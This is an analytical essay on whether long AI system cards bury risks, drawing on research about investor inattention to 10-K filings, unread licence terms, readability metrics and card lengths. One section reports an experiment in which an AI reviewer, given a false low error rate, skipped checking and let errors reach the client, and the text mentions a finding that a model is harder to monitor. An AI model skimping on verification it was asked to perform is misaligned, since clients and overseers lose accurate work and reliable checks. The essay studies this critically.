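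The largest difference is that company filings can be checked against a later, measured outcome. Every company had to report its earnings again the next year, so Li could check whether profits had lasted. If an AI company rates the risk of catastrophe as low and no catastrophe happens, the rating may still have been wrong. Narrower claims, such as whether a safeguard was running or what a model scored on a test, are easier to check. Anthropic has corrected claims of both kinds, in the cases of the missing biological weapons filters and the Sonnet 4.6 training score. With enough such corrections, researchers could test whether the original claims had appeared in longer or more cluttered documents, although they would mostly see only the errors that companies chose to publish.

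## How much of a long document do human and AI readers take in?

US companies repeat much of the previous year's wording in their financial reports, so a changed sentence often means that something has happened. *Lazy Prices* (Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen, 2018; published in the *Journal of Finance*, 2020) found that such changes tended to come before bad news, and that share prices took months to reflect them. The study is some of the strongest evidence that investors overlook information in long documents.

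### Overlooked changes

Cohen and colleagues compared annual and quarterly reports from 1995 to 2014 with the same company's report from a year earlier. They used four measures of similarity, all of which count words and ignore meaning. To illustrate them, the researchers start with the sentence "We expect demand to increase" and change it in two ways:

| Measure | "We expect worldwide demand to increase" | "We expect weakness in sales" |
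|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.91 | 0.40 |
| Jaccard similarity | 0.83 | 0.25 |
| Edits needed | 1 | 6 |

Cosine similarity compares how often each word appears in the two texts. In the first pair, one text has five words, the other has six, and they share five, which gives 5 ÷ (√5 × √6) = 0.91. Jaccard similarity divides the number of distinct words the texts share by the number that appear in either, here 5/6. The fourth measure counts the words that a word processor's document comparison marks as changed, relative to the length of the reports. All four measures gave similar results, but adding "not" to a sentence would barely affect any of them.

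Each month, the researchers sorted companies into five groups by how much their reports had changed. They then calculated the return from buying shares in the group with the least change and selling short the group with the most, a bet that those shares would do badly. After adjusting for common risks, the return was 0.18 to 0.58 per cent a month, depending on the similarity measure and the weight given to large companies. The highest figure is about 7 per cent a year.

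The paper's headline figure is much higher, at up to 188 basis points a month (over 22 per cent a year), but it comes only from changes to the risk factors section. Cohen and colleagues call their results for individual sections suggestive, not definitive.

One of their examples is Baxter International, a medical products company that published its 2009 annual report on 23 February 2010. The report mentioned the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) 71 per cent more often than the previous year's report had, and Baxter's Colleague infusion pump 182 per cent more often. In its warning about further charges for the pump, Baxter added that they could be "substantial". The share price did not react. On 24 April the *New York Times* reported that the FDA was tightening its rules on such pumps, and on 4 May that Baxter was recalling the Colleague. The shares lost over 20 per cent in the two weeks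 around the articles.

The researchers infer inattention mainly from when share prices moved. When a company announces surprising earnings, its share price usually jumps at once and then drifts further in the same direction. After a heavily reworded report, they found no measurable jump from ten days before publication to ten days after. Prices moved over the next six months, as news and earnings revealed what was hinted at in the reports, and these moves did not later reverse.

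Download records from EDGAR, the SEC's website for company reports, give some support. The site logs the internet address behind each download. When more readers had downloaded both this year's report and last year's, and so were probably comparing them, prices reacted more at publication and less afterwards. On one measure, a one-standard-deviation increase in such readers weakened the delayed reaction by 22 per cent, but the link was statistically significant for only two of the four measures. The delayed reaction also came mostly from the two thirds of reports that had no phrases such as "compared to last year", so investors seem to have coped better when the company made the comparison for them.

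### Did anybody notice?

Some traders probably noticed when a report had been heavily reworded. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied put options in *Attentive Options Traders*. A put option gives the holder the right to sell a share at a fixed price, so it works like insurance against a fall. In the weeks after a heavily reworded report, options that protect against large falls became more expensive relative to other options. The increase was greater when the new text contained more negative words.

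Cheng and colleagues think this knowledge was slow to reach share prices because the options and share markets are poorly connected. Traders with bad news often prefer options, which need less money up front and don't require borrowing shares. But most options trade infrequently, and the gap between buying and selling prices averages 12 to 13 per cent, compared with 0.15 per cent for shares. Such noisy prices make it hard for outsiders to pick out a warning.

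In line with this explanation, the delay appeared among companies with traded options, where it was worth 46 to 58 basis points a month, but was not significant among similar companies without them. If investors just weren't reading, the delay should have appeared in both groups. This counts against inattention as the whole explanation, although a non-significant result doesn't prove that there was no delay.

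The same study found no significant *Lazy Prices* effect in the larger half of companies or in the S&P 500, but an effect of about 60 basis points a month in the smaller half. Cohen and colleagues had argued that small companies were not driving their result, because it was slightly stronger when large companies were given more weight. The effect also weakened after 2010, when, according to Cheng and colleagues, the first draft of *Lazy Prices* appeared online.

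That decline may help to explain why investors missed the changes in the first place. Banerjee, Breon-Drish and Engelberg (2020), in *Discussion of "Disclosure processing costs, investors' information choice, and equity market outcomes"*, set out three reasons why investors might seem to ignore public information:

- **Cost.** Investors know that the information matters, but it takes too much effort to process. In that case, the profit they give up should be no larger than the cost of processing it. Comparing two reports with a word processor is cheap, so this explanation looks weak for *Lazy Prices*.
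- **Error.** Investors misread the information or rely too much on their own interpretation. Unless they learn, the effect should persist.
- **Unknown relevance.** Nobody yet knows that the information matters, and only experience can show it. The effect should fade as people learn.

The decline after 2010 fits the third explanation well, although cheaper software could also have caused it. An investor in 1995 could have read every word of a report without knowing that rewording was a bad sign. Readers of system cards have a similar problem, because they have few old cards from which to learn which statements come before trouble.

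### How much longer have annual reports become?

Published figures for the growth of the 10-K differ widely. Cohen and colleagues found that the average report was roughly six times as long in 2014 as in 1995. Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence (2017), in *The evolution of 10-K textual disclosure*, found that the median only doubled, from 23,000 words in 1996 to nearly 50,000 in 2013. Reading the median report would therefore take nearly three and a half hours, up from about an hour and a half. BloombergQuint's *10-K Company Filings Are Actually Worth Reading* reports a roughly fourfold increase, from about 15,000 words in 1995 to more than 60,000 in 2017.

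The average length over the whole period is nearly the same in the first two studies, at 44,430 and 45,349 words, so the gap between them must lie mainly in the lengths they report for the early or late years. Part of the gap may come from comparing an average with a median, since a few very long reports raise only the average. The samples also differ. Dyer and colleagues started a year later and left out 1996 filings from before electronic filing became mandatory. Cohen and colleagues included a form for small businesses, which could exaggerate the growth if these shorter reports were more common in the early years.

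These differences may not account for the whole gap. Doubling is the safer figure for a typical company, because Dyer and colleagues saw a very similar trend when they tracked the same companies over time.

Virtually all the observed growth came from three topics on which regulators had introduced or expanded requirements: fair value accounting, internal controls and risk factors. Regular readers had seen much of the text before. In the median report, 67 per cent of the words were in sentences containing phrases from the previous year's report. Text in sentences repeated word for word within the same report grew from 800 words to almost 3,300.

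Dyer and colleagues, summarizing their research in *The Ever-Expanding 10-K* on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, say that of the three additions to 10-K reports, only the risk factor disclosures seemed to give the market new information. These disclosures therefore arrived alongside two additions that mostly made the reports longer.

### How many people open the document?

Few people seem to download annual reports when they come out. Loughran and McDonald (2017), in *The Use of EDGAR Filings by Investors*, found that investors requested the average public company's report from EDGAR only 28.4 times immediately after filing. A few popular companies raise that average. The median company had nine requests on the day of filing, according to a passage from the study quoted in Advisor Perspectives' *Who Reads Financial Reports?* (2018).

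These numbers, from 2003 to 2012, understate how many people saw the reports. Professional investors can also read them through services such as Bloomberg. Researchers have to remove automated downloads, and may remove some human ones by mistake. The University of Notre Dame's *EDGAR Server Log*, for instance, treats any address with 50 or more downloads in a day as a robot, which could exclude a busy office whose analysts share one address. But a download doesn't mean that anyone read the report.

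Very few consumers read software licence agreements. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in every 1,000 shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those read only a small part of it. *The No-Reading Problem* (2014) describes how the software company PC Pitstop hid an offer of a reward in its licence to see whether anyone would notice. Four months passed before a user claimed the $1,000 prize.

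In an experiment for *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch asked people to join NameDrop, a fictitious social network. Under its terms of service, users' data would go to the National Security Agency and to employers, and users would pay with their first-born child. The researchers report that 98 per cent of participants missed these clauses.

The abstract of *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2016) reports that 74 per cent of the 543 participants skipped the privacy policy. The rest spent an average of 73 seconds on it, though it needed 30 minutes. The average reading time for the terms of service was 51 seconds, enough to read about 5 per cent of a text that would have taken 16 minutes to read in full.

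A later version of the experiment, with 500 adults aged 50 and over, had similar results. Public Citizen's *Study finds 83% of consumers agreed to social network terms of service* reports that 83 per cent accepted terms requiring them to give up a kidney or an eyeball, and that 77.6 per cent accepted the privacy policy without opening it.

Participants who felt overloaded with information were less likely to read the terms, which suggests that length was part of the problem. But many also saw the policies as a nuisance that delayed their use of the service, and might have skipped a short one too. People who open a system card usually want to know what is in it, so these percentages probably exaggerate how much they would miss.

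### When a few experts are enough

It may not matter that most people don't read if a few careful readers can protect everyone else. Scholars in the law and economics of contracts call this the informed-minority hypothesis. As Bakos and colleagues explain it, a competitive seller won't risk unfair terms if enough buyers read them and would go elsewhere, so buyers who don't read benefit too.

Suppose a seller makes $20 on each sale and can earn more by adding an unfair clause, but every customer who reads the clause leaves. If one customer in ten reads it, the seller loses $200 from every 100 customers, so the clause is profitable only if it brings in more than $2.22 from each of the other 90. If only two in 1,000 read it, the seller loses $40 from every 1,000 customers, and the clause is profitable if it brings in just over four cents from each customer who stays. In the 2009 version of their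 study, Bakos and colleagues concluded that their results cast doubt on the idea that a minority of readers deters sellers from adding unfair terms in the software market.

Financial markets need fewer readers because one fund with enough money can move a price, and everyone who trades at that price then benefits from its research. Use of EDGAR is also concentrated. *The Determinants and Consequences of Information Acquisition via EDGAR* (Drake, Roulstone and Thornock, 2015) found that the average user visited very few times a quarter, while a small group visited almost daily and opened many filings. The lack of any significant delay among S&P 500 companies suggests that relying on a small group of readers works reasonably well where many experts are watching.

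Experts also need a reason to share what they find. An options trader who spots bad news in a 10-K profits by trading before others understand it, whereas a journalist or safety researcher gains by publishing what they find in a system card. Discoveries in system cards may therefore spread faster.

Leading AI companies, like S&P 500 companies, are closely watched. Specialists quickly found the gap in Anthropic's biological weapons filters, although people who relied on the news could easily have missed it. If a less closely watched developer published a similar disclosure, specialists might not read it at all.

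### Can AI models read everything?

A language model can read much faster than any of these people. Anthropic's 319-page system card is roughly 150,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), and some leading models have accepted a million or more tokens at once since 2024. But for a while, models could accept more text than they could reliably use.

In 2025, Ali Modarressi and colleagues introduced NoLiMa, a test of how well AI models find information in long texts. They hid a single sentence in a long text, for example one saying that a character lives next to the Semper Opera House, and then asked which character had been to Dresden. The question and the sentence share no useful keywords, so the model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden. Most models available at the time did far worse with 32,000 tokens of text than with a short passage.

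Much stronger models have since replaced the ones tested, so the scores are out of date, but the test shows that a search is harder when the model can't rely on matching words. A search for "monitor" would find AISI's conclusion about Mythos 5, but if a reader asks how misbehaviour might go unnoticed, the model has to connect the question to that conclusion.

Current models rarely make mistakes when facts are clearly labelled. In October 2026, Lijo had Claude Haiku 5.5 write 140 short financial briefs (*Counting the Bandages*, 2026). Each gave revenue, net income and operating margin for three companies, so the model had to combine facts from several places. All 1,260 figures were correct. The underlying reports came out after Haiku's training data was collected, so it could not have memorised the answers.

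### A reviewer that chose not to look

Lijo's experiment mainly tested how carefully an AI reviewer checks another AI's work. In 540 separate sessions, AIs wrote or checked briefs. Some drafts contained one deliberate error, such as transposed digits or a figure from the wrong period. The reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time, and nine lookups covered the whole brief.

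Under the instructions, a lookup counted as three minutes and an error that reached the client counted as ten hours, or 600 minutes. Checking everything took 27 minutes, so it was worthwhile if more than 4.5 per cent of drafts contained an error.

When Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate, the reviewer mostly followed this arithmetic. At an error rate of 2 per cent, it checked nothing in three quarters of reviews. At 10 per cent and above, it checked every line in every review and caught every error. It checked some lines but not others in only 4 per cent of reviews, even though a partial check was useful. In a separate test, the reviewer caught 32 per cent of errors when allowed one lookup per draft and 48 per cent when allowed three.

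Lijo then gave the reviewer 40 drafts with a true error rate of 30 per cent but said that the rate was 3 per cent. The reviewer looked up nothing in 29 of the 40 reviews. Nine of the 12 errors reached the client, so 22.5 per cent of all briefs contained an error, compared with none when the reviewer knew the true rate. If the rate had been 3 per cent, skipping the check would have meant a smaller expected loss of time, 18 minutes instead of 27. The reviewer could recognise errors, and it corrected one whenever it looked up a line that exposed it.

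Warning the reviewer did little good. In another 40 reviews, the instructions were to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified, but seven errors still got through. In 26 of these reviews, the model wrote that the 3 per cent figure was unverified but checked nothing.

This test measured checking effort, using one reviewer model and nine figures per draft, so it can't show how well an AI reads hundreds of pages. But it suggests one way a long document could mislead a capable AI reader. A system card usually opens with the company's own risk rating, and a model that starts from a rating of "low" may search the remaining pages less thoroughly. A reader test could check this by changing only the rating on the first page. People who check the work of AI agents face a related problem, because they also have to decide how much to trust the work before they look at it.

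### What a summary leaves out

Most people who use AI to read a long document will ask for a summary. A 500-word summary of the Mythos 5 card has about one word for every 223 in the original, so the model has to leave out nearly everything, including most of the qualifications.

In 2025, Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee compared 4,900 AI summaries of scientific texts with the originals to study the loss of qualifications. They looked for conclusions that had become broader than the evidence allowed, as when a finding about the patients in one trial becomes a claim about patients in general. Most of the ten models broadened conclusions in this way even when asked to be accurate, and the three worst did so in 26 to 73 per cent of cases. In a direct comparison, AI summaries had nearly five times the odds of containing a broad generalisation as summaries written by people.

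Newer models in the study tended to do worse than older ones, so general progress in AI had not fixed the problem by then. The study's percentages may not apply to current models, because the models it tested are now well over a year old.

Summaries of AISI's and Anthropic's views on Mythos 5, which only partly agree, could easily contain the same kind of error. A one-line summary might be that the model is harder to monitor, or that Anthropic considers it no harder to monitor than an earlier model. Both have some basis in the card, but they would give readers opposite impressions.

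A summariser also has to select what is important. If it relies on the headings, the executive summary and the space given to each subject, it will reproduce the company's emphasis and leave out buried facts. A model can't tailor a summary to a particular reader unless the prompt includes what matters to that reader. A customer choosing a model for office work and an official deciding whether to rely on a monitor need different summaries of the same card, but both may type "summarise this".

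More specific requests can help. A reader could ask for every place where an outside tester disagrees with the company, with page numbers and the original wording. That request should turn up the AISI passage even if the reader doesn't know it exists, and the page numbers would let the reader check the answer without reading the whole card. Experts could write and share a list of such requests, which would let people with no specialist knowledge search a document as an expert would.

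AI models can also compare successive editions of a document, which investors neglected to do in *Lazy Prices*. A model could list every rating that changed between two editions of a risk report, including ratings that the company revised retrospectively. Listing every change in wording works for a 10-K because most of the text stays the same, but it would be less useful for a risk report that is almost entirely new, because the list would be nearly as long as the report.

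None of these methods can recover what a company left out, such as the dates that Anthropic's review of its test runs covered. A model with the right instructions could point out that the dates are missing, but any dates it supplied from the same document would be made up.

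## What do readability and length metrics detect?

A reader test needs volunteers and a list of facts to ask them about, so nobody can run one on every document, whereas a formula can score thousands of documents in seconds. Accounting researchers have tried many formulas on company filings. Most detect either difficult sentences or extra text, and a document can bury an important fact without scoring badly on any of them.

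### The Fog index

Robert Gunning developed the Fog index in 1952. The formula is:

Fog = 0.4 × (average words per sentence + percentage of words with three or more syllables)

A text with 20 words per sentence and 15 per cent long words scores 0.4 × (20 + 15) = 14. The score estimates how many years of formal education a reader needs to follow the text on first reading, so 14 corresponds to about two years of college.

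A readability formula based on average sentence length and the share of long words does not measure a document's length. If a company pastes the same text ten times, neither input changes, so a 30-page document that scores 14 still scores 14 at 300 pages.

The Fog index remains popular. *The Fog index in accounting research* (Efretuei and Hussainey, 2023) reviewed 126 articles and found that the index had contributed mainly to studies of whether managers obfuscate. The main difficulty was separating obfuscation from the real complexity of a company's affairs, which Bushee and colleagues had tried to do using analysts' questions.

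*Measuring Readability in Financial Disclosures* (Loughran and McDonald, 2014) argued that both parts of the Fog index work badly on company filings. Counting long words is misleading because the most common ones in business are easy. The filings it studied contained about 48,000 different long words, but just 52 of these made up over a quarter of all occurrences, according to *Measuring Firm Complexity* (Loughran and McDonald, 2023). The most frequent were "financial", "company", "interest", "agreement" and "including", which anyone who reads a 10-K to make an investment would understand. If "company" makes up 2 per cent of a report's words, replacing it with "firm" lowers the Fog index by 0.8, five times the gap Li found between loss-making and profitable companies. Words like "evaluation" and "capability" would also raise a system card's score.

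Sentence length is a more reasonable guide to difficulty, but it is hard to measure in a document full of headings, tables and lists. Suppose software counts only 40 sentences in a 1,000-word passage that has 50, because some list items have no full stops. The measured average rises from 20 words to 25, which raises the Fog index by 2.

In Loughran and McDonald's sample, filings with longer sentences also tended to have a smaller share of long words, according to *NLP in Finance and Accounting (IV)* (2022), a set of research notes. This is awkward for the formula, which treats both as signs of difficulty.

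Readability scores have also matched human judgement poorly. *In Search of Meaning* (2019) found no evidence that Fog reflects how specialist organisations perceive the quality of financial reports. Newer methods may not be much better. *Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods* (2025) found that traditional formulas, commercial systems and leading AI models of the time were all poor predictors of how easily adults read a text.

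### File size

Instead, Loughran and McDonald proposed using the logarithm of the size, in megabytes, of the complete text file that a company submits to EDGAR. This measure is easy to replicate because it doesn't require counting sentences or syllables. Unlike the Fog index, it also rises when a company pastes the same text ten times.

Loughran and McDonald tested filing size as a measure of readability on nearly 67,000 annual reports (10-Ks) filed between 1994 and 2011. They defined readability as the effective communication of information relevant to a company's value, so they looked at how well investors and analysts understood the company after it filed. After larger filings, share prices fluctuated more, analysts' forecasts differed more, and earnings were further from what analysts expected. These links remained after they controlled for other variables. They advised the SEC to worry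 less about style, which hardly differs between 10-Ks, and to encourage managers to write more concisely, although not through simple page limits.

File size measures more than text. Bonsall, Leone and colleagues (2017), in *A plain English measure of financial reporting readability*, warned that much of the variation in 10-K file size over time comes from formatting code and embedded documents. Loughran and McDonald knew about these insertions, but used the full file because its size closely tracked that of the text alone. Researchers now usually remove everything except the text. The size of what remains has a correlation of over 0.99 with the number of words, so it is little more than a convenient word count. An evaluator would need to clean a system card in the same way, because the text of the Mythos 5 card takes up less than 0.6 megabytes and a few detailed charts could exceed that.

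A more serious objection is that file size also measures how complicated the company is. A bank with 40 subsidiaries has more to report than a chain of bakeries, and its earnings may be harder to predict however clear its report is. In 2014, Loughran and McDonald thought their result was not simply due to complexity. By 2016, they had concluded that file size probably reflected some of a company's overall complexity as well as the readability of its report.

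Loughran and McDonald's 2023 article measures complexity itself, which they define as anything about a company that makes its value harder to estimate. They started with 374 words that suggest complicated affairs, such as "bankruptcies", "lawsuit" and "swaps", then used a statistical method to select the 53 that best predicted audit fees, unexpected earnings and share price volatility. Unexpected earnings and volatility had also been part of the evidence that file size measures readability. The same outcomes can therefore be evidence of either poor readability or complexity, so it is unclear how much of the uncertainty after a long report comes from the writing.

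Longer reports can also help investors. According to *NLP in Finance and Accounting (IV)*, a 2009 study by Christian Leuz and Catherine Schrand found that companies lengthened their 10-Ks after the Enron scandal to be more transparent, and that this lowered their cost of capital.

### Plain-English scores

Bonsall and colleagues proposed the Bog index, which uses commercial software to check for faults that the SEC's guide to plain English warns against. The index has three components:

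Bog = Sentence Bog + Word Bog − Pep

- **Sentence Bog** is the square of the average sentence length, divided by 35. An average of 20 words gives 11.4 and an average of 30 gives 25.7, so long sentences have a disproportionate effect.
- **Word Bog** adds up penalties for difficult words and for faults such as passive verbs, legal terms and wordy phrases, then multiplies the total by 250 and divides it by the number of words. The difficulty penalties come from a list of over 200,000 words and depend on how familiar each word is, so a long but familiar word like "company" need not count as difficult.
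- **Pep** gives credit for names, interesting words and variety in sentence length.

Bonsall and colleagues validated the Bog index with controlled experiments and a change in the rules on prospectus writing. It is probably a better measure of prose than Fog, and it catches padding within a sentence, such as "in the event that" instead of "if". But all three of its components are averages or rates, so pasting the text ten times leaves the score unchanged too. Loughran and McDonald argue that the index doesn't answer their more basic criticism that writing style varies little between 10-Ks and nobody knows what score a company should aim for.

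### Bloat

A word count can't distinguish 300 necessary pages from 300 padded ones. Bloat is an attempt to do this by measuring how much of a document disappears when a language model summarises it:

Bloat = 1 − (summary length ÷ original length)

If a 10,000-word report shrinks to 2,500 words, its bloat is 75 per cent.

*Bloated Disclosures* (Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev, 2023) used GPT-3.5 Turbo to summarise management discussions and earnings calls from 2009 to 2020, without setting a length. The paper reported that summaries averaged about 25 per cent of the original length for management discussions and 30 per cent for calls. It also reported that bloat was higher when companies made losses, and that prices reflected information less efficiently when bloat was high.

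Their main illustration was Disney's earnings call in November 2022. After poor results, the chief executive, Bob Chapek, spent part of the call talking about celebrations, including his family's Halloween visit to Disneyland. The call had the highest bloat of any Disney call in the sample, and the model reduced nearly two paragraphs about the celebrations to one short sentence.

But Kim and colleagues say in a notice on the paper that their findings are preliminary and that they are re-evaluating their data, methods and conclusions. The paper is therefore only weak evidence that loss-making companies write bloated reports or that bloat harms markets. Anyone can apply its definition of bloat, but the paper doesn't provide validated evidence about what a high score means.

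The bloat score also just measures length again if a model tends to write summaries of the same length whatever it is given. With summaries of about 500 words, a 2,000-word memo has a bloat of 75 per cent and the Mythos 5 card has a bloat of 99.6 per cent, regardless of how well Anthropic wrote the card. An evaluator could reduce the problem by comparing documents of similar length, or by summarising each document in sections of equal length.

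A related measure of short AI answers has better evidence behind it. *ConCISE* (Ghafari, Kol and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to shorten an answer in three ways: by paraphrasing it, by selecting its most relevant sentences and by deleting unnecessary words. The score averages the three results. To test it, the researchers took answers to questions about 50 Wikipedia pages and had GPT-4o write padded versions with the same facts. The score's correlation with human ratings of conciseness was between 0.47 and 0.63, depending on which model did the shortening. When people compared two answers, the score ranked the same answer as more concise at least 90 per cent of the time.

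When a model was asked directly which answer was more concise, its choice matched people's only 39 per cent of the time. Evaluators may therefore detect padding better by having a model shorten the text than by asking for its judgement, although newer models might judge better. The test covered only short answers that the researchers had padded on purpose. Ghafari and colleagues also warn that some details, such as regulatory disclosures in finance, can look redundant but be critical.

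*Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) sets a minimum length for a correct and clear answer to each question, then measures how far a chatbot's answer exceeds it. This works for questions that need only a brief answer. To apply it to a system card, someone would first have to write the shortest adequate card, which means deciding which risks its readers need to know about.

### Repetition, boilerplate and recycled text

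Some padding is easier to detect because the same wording appears elsewhere. Dyer and colleagues calculated several measures of such repetition for 75,991 annual reports. Redundancy is repetition within a report, stickiness is the reuse of last year's text, and boilerplate is generic wording that many companies share. Companies for which new disclosure rules were less relevant often responded with text that scored especially high on all three, which suggests that the measures detect padding. But Dyer and colleagues caution that none of them directly measures how useful the content is.

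Repetition can also help readers. *Repetition, Interactivity, and Investors' Processing of Firm Disclosures* reports an experiment in which repeating information within a filing improved investors' processing of it. The effect on their processing of the rest of the filing depended on how interactive the document was. The usual remedy for a buried fact is to repeat it in the summary. If Anthropic had copied AISI's conclusion about monitoring into the key findings and kept the full quotation on page 215, the card would have been better for readers but scored slightly worse on redundancy.

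Compressibility is a quick way to measure repetition. A program such as zip replaces a repeated passage with a short reference to the earlier copy, so a repetitive file shrinks more. Compressing two editions of a report together also shows roughly how much of the second is new, because recycled text adds little to the size. But ordinary zip compares text only with the previous 32,768 characters, or about 15 pages of a system card. It would miss a paragraph repeated on pages 50 and 250, so an evaluator needs a program that searches further back.

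These methods work best on identical wording. A newer approach can also catch paraphrases by converting each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. Rajabalizadeh (2026) used embeddings alongside four dictionary-based measures to study the repetition of climate disclosures in 12,533 annual reports. Embeddings are unreliable for finding small but important changes, because they can give nearly the same numbers to "we kept a record" and "we kept no record".

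Specificity, another measure from Dyer and colleagues, is how often a text mentions particular people, places, organisations, times or numbers. It would score "around 8 per cent of episodes" higher than "a small fraction of episodes". Anthropic has used both phrases to describe accidental supervision of a model's reasoning. However, a document full of exact figures can still make the important one hard to find.

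Dyer and colleagues also used a topic model, which infers topics from words that tend to occur together, to trace where each topic appeared. In many reports, the typical topic had over 100 words in each of three separate sections. Of these methods, this one comes closest to testing for scattering, one of the IFRS Foundation's five examples of obscured information. However, someone still has to read the passages to distinguish scattering from helpful repetition.

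### A padded passage and a plain one

Suppose an AI company has to disclose that a filter failed and that it has no record of what happened in the meantime. It could write:

> Our biosecurity filter failed for nine days in May, and we kept no record of what users asked the model.

Or it could write:

> We take safety seriously at each stage of our work. Our filters screen each request. No filter works all of the time. In May, our biosecurity filter failed for nine days. Our team quickly fixed it. We learn a lot from events like this. In those nine days, we kept no record of what users asked the model. Good records help us serve users well. Our filters screen each request. We take safety seriously at each stage of our work.

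| Measure | Plain version | Padded version |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 20 | 80 |
| Fog index | 10.0 | 4.7 |
| Sentence Bog | 11.4 | 1.8 |
| Share of words in sentences that appear more than once | 0% | 38% |
| Bloat, using the plain version as the summary | 0% | 75% |

The padded version has much better Fog and Sentence Bog scores because its sentences are shorter. Each sentence is easy to read. The other three measures detect the padding, but none of them depends on whether the company kept records. Changing "no record" to "a record" in both versions would make the company's position much better but leave every number in the table the same.

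Bloat also depends on what the summariser keeps. A model might reduce the padded version to "The company takes safety seriously and quickly fixed a filter fault in May." This summary has only 13 words, so bloat rises to 84 per cent, but it no longer mentions the missing records. Ghafari and colleagues had a model check that each shortened answer kept the original's meaning and names, which should catch some such errors.

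### How to game the scores

If a regulator or customer rewarded companies for good scores, each measure would give them a way to improve the number without helping readers:

| Measure | Way to improve the score |
|---|---|
| Fog index | Split long sentences or add short ones |
| Bog index | Add names and vary the length of sentences |
| Word count or file size | Move text to another document or leave facts out |
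| Redundancy and compressibility | Reword each repeated passage |
| Boilerplate | Replace standard phrases with unusual ones |
| Stickiness | Reword last year's text without updating it |
| Specificity | Add unimportant names, dates and figures |
| Bloat | Add minor facts that a summariser will want to keep |

Rewording 300 pages used to take staff a long time, but a language model can now do it quickly. Combining several measures would make them harder to game, since adding short sentences improves the Fog score but increases the word count. A company could still fill a document with new, specific and clearly written facts that don't matter.

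Whether a fact is material depends on the reader's decision, and none of the formulas uses any information about that decision. The missing records matter a great deal to an official who needs to know whether anyone misused the model, but perhaps not at all to a customer comparing prices. An evaluator therefore has to list the facts that a particular reader needs. With that list, even a crude measure, such as the number of words before each fact, becomes more useful. The plain version mentions the missing records after ten words, and the padded version mentions them after 44.

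## Do AI system cards bury risks?

Some AI system cards leave important bad news out of their opening summaries, while others put it in the first few lines. The summary of Anthropic's 319-page card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for instance, omits two unfavourable findings by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Other companies publish much shorter cards, but short cards often contain no such findings.

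### How long are the cards?

In 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, compared the documents seven AI companies published with their leading models. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 had 122 pages, almost four times as many as OpenAI's card for o3 and o4-mini. The institute found no card for xAI's Grok 3.

Anthropic's cards have grown a lot since then. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called that model's card a 150-page book. *Anthropic Releases Claude Opus 4.6 System Card* (2026) gives the next card's length as 212 pages, and AllThings.How's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card* gives 232 for the one after that. One critic counted 244 pages in the card for Claude Mythos Preview, but Anthropic's table of contents lists an appendix on page 245.

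OpenAI publishes its cards as web pages without page numbers. The GPT-6 Astra card has about 28,000 words, according to Free Systems' comparison website *Model Cards*. At 350 words a page, that is about 80 pages.

| Company | Models | Date | Pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick | 2025 | 14.5 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | 17 |
| OpenAI | o3 and o4-mini | 2025 | 31.5 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about 80 |
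| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 122 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 150 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 212 |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 245 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 232 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June 2026 | 319 |

The length of Anthropic's longest card grew 2.6-fold in just over a year, while the median 10-K took 17 years to double. The median model card on Hugging Face is about 238 words long and would fit on a single page of any of these documents.

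Page counts make a company's disclosures look shorter than they are when the company splits them across several documents. In its Gemini 2.5 Pro card, Google linked to a 45-page technical paper and promised a fuller report later. OpenAI kept some safety results on a separate web page covering nine models, and Anthropic published another 25 pages on the safeguards for Opus 4. Moving material to another document shortens the card, but readers then have to know that the other document exists.

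### How do companies divide up the pages?

The Future of Life Institute also counted how many pages of each card covered different kinds of test. "Severe risks" here means dangers such as helping someone build a biological weapon.

| Pages on | Claude Opus 4 | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday safety | 10.5 (9%) | 7 (22%) | 2 (12%) | 2 (14%) |
| Severe risks | 36 (30%) | 16 (51%) | 8 (47%) | 1 (7%) |
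| Outside testers' results | 2 (2%) | 5 (16%) | 0.5 (3%) | none listed |

Anthropic published by far the most about severe risks, but OpenAI and Google gave the subject a larger share of their cards. The difference was greatest for outside testers' results, which made up about one-sixth of the o3 card and 1/61 of the Opus 4 card. The Opus 4 card had a 29-page assessment of the model's alignment, which the institute described as the industry's first comprehensive one.

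The contents pages of two later Anthropic cards show where the extra length came from:

| Subject | Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 91 | 119 |
| Capability benchmarks | 15 | 56 |
| Tests under Anthropic's scaling policy | 31 | 42 |
| Model welfare | 39 | 34 |
| Safeguards, bias and agent safety | 17 | 29 |
| Cybersecurity | 7 | 12 |
| Staff impressions of the model | 20 | 0 |
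| Front matter, introduction and other appendices | 25 | 27 |
| Total | 245 | 319 |

Benchmarks account for 41 of the 74 extra pages. They probably do little to hide safety findings, because they come after all the safety chapters and are easy to skip. The alignment chapter is more of a problem, because AISI's conclusion that Mythos 5 is harder to monitor is on the 118th of the chapter's 119 pages.

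### Seven pages on cybersecurity

Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to selected partners, largely because it was so good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Six days after the launch, *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, complained that only seven of the system card's 244 pages were about the claim that the model was too dangerous to release.

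The count is right. The cybersecurity chapter runs from page 47 to page 53, less than 3 per cent of the card. But Anthropic also discussed its decision on pages 10, 13 and 14, and referred readers to a separate technical post for the details.

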